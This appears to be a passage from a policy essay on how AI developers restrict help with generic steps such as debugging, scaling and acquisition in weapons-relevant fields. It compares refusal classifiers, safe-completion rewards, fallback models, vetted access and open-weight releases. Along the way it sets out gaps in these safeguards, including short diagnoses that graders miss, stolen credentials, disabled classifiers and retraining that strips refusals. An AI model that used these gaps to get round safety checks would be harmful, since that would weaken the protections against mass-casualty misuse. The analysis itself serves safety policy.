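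Marking has an advantage for generic steps because developers can keep all the troubleshooting text. But the program that places the markers looks for sentences whose wording closely resembles lists of keywords, so it would probably miss a plain description of how to trace a fault. The model would then have to recognise the danger from the object in the question. Lee and colleagues tested the method mostly on questions about biological knowledge, with a second trial in computer security. They didn't test whether a model trained this way would refuse to explain a failed experiment in a hazardous field and still help the brewer with her sour batch.

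## How do AI developers treat generic steps in deployed systems?

Deployed models can already help with generic steps such as tracing a fault. Since 2025, developers have tried four ways of limiting the help that models give: refusing a narrow class of dangerous requests, answering sensitive questions in less detail, passing those questions to a weaker model, and giving full answers only to people they have vetted. All four target dangerous subjects or purposes rather than kinds of step, so their effect on generic steps is mostly incidental.

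### Refusing only the most dangerous part

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with added protections against helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education build such weapons. Anthropic's classifiers checked questions and answers in real time and blocked "a narrow class of potentially harmful information".

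This left most generic help available. Someone who asked about suppliers, larger vessels or a failed culture would usually get an ordinary answer unless the conversation came close to the subject of a known weapon. That was reasonable for the threat Anthropic had in mind. A novice lacks the specific knowledge as well as everything else, and if a task needs every step, withholding one is enough to prevent it. Withholding specific knowledge also affects honest users the least, because so few of them ask for it.

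Anthropic's own evidence suggested that some of the danger comes from generic help. The company gave volunteers up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the main steps of the process, and volunteers who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. This kind of planning is partly ordinary project work, so generic help may explain some of the gain, but Anthropic didn't publish a breakdown showing how much.

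Anthropic also remarked that a capable model might help in real time when someone struggles with an unfamiliar process, which a website can't do. Such help is essentially debugging, which the classifiers mostly did not block. Anthropic had little laboratory evidence at that point. In a 2024 pilot with fairly basic tasks, it saw no sign of uplift, and even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, but the pilot had just eight participants, too few to show much either way.

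A narrow filter is least effective against people who already have the specific knowledge. A trained scientist in a weapons programme doesn't need a recipe, but may well want to know why a process keeps failing. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was worried about such people. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warned that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

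Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a broad biology block, which covered more subjects but still had no rule about kinds of step. The block now covered a virologist's question about a failed culture. At launch, it might also have caught our brewer's question about a sour batch, since bacteria often cause souring, but the biology rules would not have stopped her from asking about malt suppliers.

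### Giving less detail

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether to answer or refuse based on the question. A model could refuse one person but give the same information in full to another whose wording sounded innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which assesses whether the answer is safe instead.

The model first learns from examples to consult a written policy and choose one of three responses. It can answer in full, answer in general terms without operational detail, or decline while explaining why and suggesting alternatives. It then practises on more questions, and a grader gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

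r = h × s

An answer that clearly or severely breaks the policy gets a safety score of 0, so its total score is also 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores low because it is unhelpful. A refusal that directs the user to something useful scores higher, because the grader counts that as indirect help.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. It compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with a language model grading the answers. On dual-use prompts, the version trained with the new method was safer than the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than its predecessor o3, though those models also differ in many other ways.

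Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also found the new small model safer and more helpful than the refusal-trained one. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's on 620 prompts related to biological risk, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The new small model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, although the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

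This is good evidence that graded answers work better than a plain choice between compliance and refusal. It doesn't show how well they work for each generic step, because the researchers reported results by intent and subject rather than by the kind of help.

### Is there a less detailed way to find a fault?

The test in OpenAI's policy is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and the policy lists troubleshooting as one way an answer could do so. The usual remedy is to keep the answer general. A general answer about acquisition or scaling can still be useful. A user can learn how companies choose suppliers, or why large vessels behave differently from small ones, and still have most of the work to do. But a general answer about debugging often amounts to textbook advice such as "change one thing at a time".

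Suppose our brewer's sour batch has eight equally likely causes, and she tests them one by one. On average she needs 4.5 tests to find the right one. A hint that rules out half of the causes cuts this to 2.5, and an adviser who names the cause cuts it to 1. So debugging help does vary in degree, but the degree depends on how many causes the answer rules out, not on how much technical detail it contains. "It isn't the temperature" could save her several batches, yet a judge looking for quantities or step-by-step instructions would find none in it.

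The reward formula adds a difficulty. In this invented example, the detailed answers have the same safety score because the grader considers each a borderline breach:

| | Detailed answer | General answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Help with buying equipment** | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 |
| **Help with finding a fault** | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 |

Training would favour the general answer about equipment but the detailed answer about the fault, because a general answer about the fault would lose most of the help. To stop training from favouring the detailed diagnosis, the grader would have to score it below 0.3 for safety or reward a well-explained refusal more highly. How well the formula works therefore depends on how well the grader recognises dangerous diagnoses, and short ones are easy to miss. *OpenSafeIntent* found that general answers aren't reliably safe, which suggests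 the same problem.

Refusing to diagnose a fault in a dangerous object is therefore probably better than diagnosing it vaguely. OpenAI's policy already applies this approach to people who state a harmful aim. The model should decline to give them even a general answer that it would give to anyone else.

### Handing the question to a weaker model

Anthropic's fallback also gives the user less help, but it does so by having a less capable model answer. Anthropic currently sends flagged biology and chemistry questions from its Fable models to Opus 5, along with a few kinds of AI development work. It sends flagged requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8.

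The classifiers check everything Fable reads, so the handling of a generic question can depend on its context. "Why did this fail?" might go to Opus if the user has attached a virology paper, even though the question itself contains no biology. This is a fairly sensible way to treat a generic step, since the danger comes from what the step is applied to.

Fallback protects the public only as far as the stronger model would have helped more than the best other source:

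protection = chance of success with the strong model − chance with the best alternative

The user's alternative to the strong model might be the fallback model, a competitor's model or a textbook. Suppose a user could succeed 40% of the time with the strong model, 25% with the fallback and 30% with something freely available. Switching that user to the fallback lowers their chance of success by only 10 percentage points, because they can use the freely available option instead. A weaker fallback would not lower it further, and would give honest users worse answers.

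Debugging further reduces the protection from falling back to a less capable model, because repeated attempts narrow the gap between what users can achieve with a weaker model and with a stronger one. Fallback therefore works best where attempts are slow, expensive or risky.

The larger difficulty is that weaker models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives test scores in the two fields that the company restricts most. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for vetted users, but not Opus 5.5, which is less capable.

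| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designing proteins that bind to a target** | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| **Rediscovering known software flaws** | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| **Simulated hacking scenarios** | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |

With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beats Mythos 5.1 on all three. So by the time Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic's cheaper line of models had an ability that the company had kept for vetted users in September. Mythos 5.2 is further ahead, but however wide the gap, sending malicious users to Opus is no longer a safeguard if Opus can give them significant uplift.

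Anthropic can keep using an older model as the fallback or put stronger safeguards on the newer one, and it is doing some of both. Biology questions still go to Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5, and Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have safeguards that can switch users to another model. Both approaches gradually make fallback more like the refusal it was meant to replace, because an older model becomes a worse substitute with each new release, and safeguards on the fallback leave some people without an answer.

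For now, Fable 5.2's stricter safeguards have little effect on many users. On a test in which models carry out scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. The safeguards have a greater effect on people whose whole field is restricted.

### Full help for people the developer has checked

Developers use trusted access to try to learn what a request doesn't show about the user. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an unusually direct version. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further in the life sciences and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI's main safeguard is choosing which customers can use it.

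An organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has good governance and safety oversight, and can control who uses the model. OpenAI also verifies that a private applicant is a real business and screens it for compliance problems. Selected government bodies can apply separately for work such as biodefence and public-health preparedness. Approved customers may give access only to staff who need it, and must have their own controls against insider misuse.

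OpenAI looks for misuse through classifiers, patterns in an organisation's activity, information from the customer and, in some cases, specialist review, but it doesn't use automated monitors to block the model's answers in real time. If it suspects misuse, it can ask for an explanation, restrict access or end it. Reviewers also check whether activity fits the purpose that OpenAI approved. This check is useful for generic steps because a request that would be ordinary from most people can look unusual for a known project. For example, a vaccine laboratory has obvious reasons to ask about scaling up, but few to ask how to keep a shipment from being noticed.

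Help with debugging is one of the main benefits these customers get. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8% on a test of how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the results, which covers uses from troubleshooting to optimisation. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI notes that it had no specific training in virology. This fits Polanyi's view that diagnostic skill depends partly on the subject, although one comparison of two models is weak evidence.

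Anthropic began with security work rather than biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 would go to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic deployed the model through Project Glasswing, whose partners had already used an earlier Mythos model to secure important software.

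Biologists waited longer for access. By August, Anthropic had begun to enrol participants in a life sciences access programme it was developing with the government. Researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards for biology but doesn't remove them. A biologist approved by Anthropic may therefore still be blocked by a filter, while one using OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won't have an answer blocked midway. OpenAI's approach interrupts legitimate work less, but relies more on vetting and on checks after the fact.

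Security testers apply through a separate Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access since October. For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic distinguishes work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from dangerous work that defenders also need, such as exploiting a vulnerability to show that it exists. An ordinary application can unlock only the second kind. In effect, Anthropic sorts requests by how often they are harmful, and a user's identity changes the answer only for types of request that are harmful rarely enough.

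### Who is left out, and who gets in

Vetting organisations is easier than vetting everyone, but it excludes people who don't belong to a suitable one. Cost can also limit access. The Cyber Verification Program isn't open to people on Anthropic's free plan, and Mythos 5.2 costs at least $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits for a scientific project, but these don't help a researcher who fails the vetting.

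Governments can also exclude people by nationality. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries before it released Mythos 5. Then, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

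The opposite worry is that a trusted person misuses the model. Vetting mainly shows that an institution is real and well run, but a single employee could cause harm. Righetti's estimates allow a rough comparison between restricted and open access. If a programme admitted 50,000 biology PhDs with laboratory training, its vetting screened out nobody dangerous, and the model passed both of his test thresholds, the programme would add about 0.002 deliberate releases of a virus a year on his central figures, or one in 500 years. Giving everyone the same model without safeguards would add about 0.055 a year, or one in 18 years. Restricting access to the programme would therefore avoid about 96% of the added risk even if the vetting were useless, because the group is small.

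That is a strong argument for trusted access, but the estimate has two weaknesses. People who plan harm have more reason than their colleagues to apply, so they could be more common among applicants than among biologists in general. Righetti's model also covers only individuals and small groups. A state weapons programme could apply through a respectable institute whose own managers would run the controls against insiders.

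Real cases suggest other gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Even if every contractor was honest, Anthropic had trusted them further than it intended. Anthropic also reports that some misuse involves stolen or misappropriated customer credentials. Checking the original customer doesn't stop someone who has taken over the account.

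In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work could support weapons development. There is no sign that any of them had trusted access, but at least one had an institutional background that would help an application for it. Monitoring after admission therefore matters as much as the initial check. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule supports this monitoring for Mythos models, although some security customers are exempt for now.

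### What the general rules add

These treatments operate alongside rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, concerns how people use its models and doesn't ban whole industries. Under such a policy, help with purchasing can be misuse if it serves a prohibited purpose, even when no single request would trigger a classifier. Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Classifiers assess a generic step in real time, mostly by what it is applied to, while investigators can consider its purpose, often after the model has already helped.

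The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bars dangerous and illegal activities, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for stronger protections when a model reaches a "critical capability level" in a field such as hacking or weapons of mass destruction. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, both focus on harmful activities, and neither restricts debugging or scaling in general.

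### Models that anyone can download

People can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own or rented computers. Google and OpenAI publish such models and also run hosted services. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't check who they are, send their questions to a weaker model or make them run a classifier. The model's tendency to refuse or give cautious general answers comes with the download, but further training can remove it. Filtering the original training data has a longer-lasting effect, though it removes facts much better than it removes skill at troubleshooting.

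A restriction on generic steps can be defeated by any downloadable model that is good enough for the task, even if the best hosted model is better. Comparing suppliers or finding ordinary software bugs doesn't require the most capable model. In difficult research biology, where the best hosted models are more likely to have a useful lead, a restriction can gain time. Using Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, a restriction that prevented all of that extra risk for six months, until a downloadable model caught up, would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths.

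Driving people to downloaded models also has a downside for safety. Anthropic learned about the missile group in Yemen because its members used Claude, including to ask why a test had failed. If Claude had refused all debugging, they might have used a model that nobody was monitoring. This is a reason to prefer fallback or monitored help when a request is only mildly suspicious, but it is a poor reason to help someone whose plan to attack people is already clear.

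The table compares treatments of generic steps that involve a sensitive object, such as a dangerous virus or someone else's network. Each treatment is meant to let the model help when the object is ordinary, such as a brewery tank.

| | Acquisition | Scaling | Avoiding detection | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow refusal** | Answered unless close to a known weapon | Answered unless close to a known weapon | Mostly outside the weapons filter | Answered unless close to a known weapon |
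| **Less detail** | General overview | General principles | General overview, or refusal if the aim is harmful | Little useful help remains, or a short answer gives too much |
| **Fallback** | Weaker model answers | Weaker model answers | Weaker model answers or refuses | Weaker model answers, and repeated attempts narrow the gap |
| **Trusted access** | Help for approved work | Help for approved work | Mainly for verified security testers, within limits | Help for approved work, often a large benefit |
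| **Any of these on a downloaded model** | No lasting restriction | No lasting restriction | No lasting restriction | No lasting restriction |
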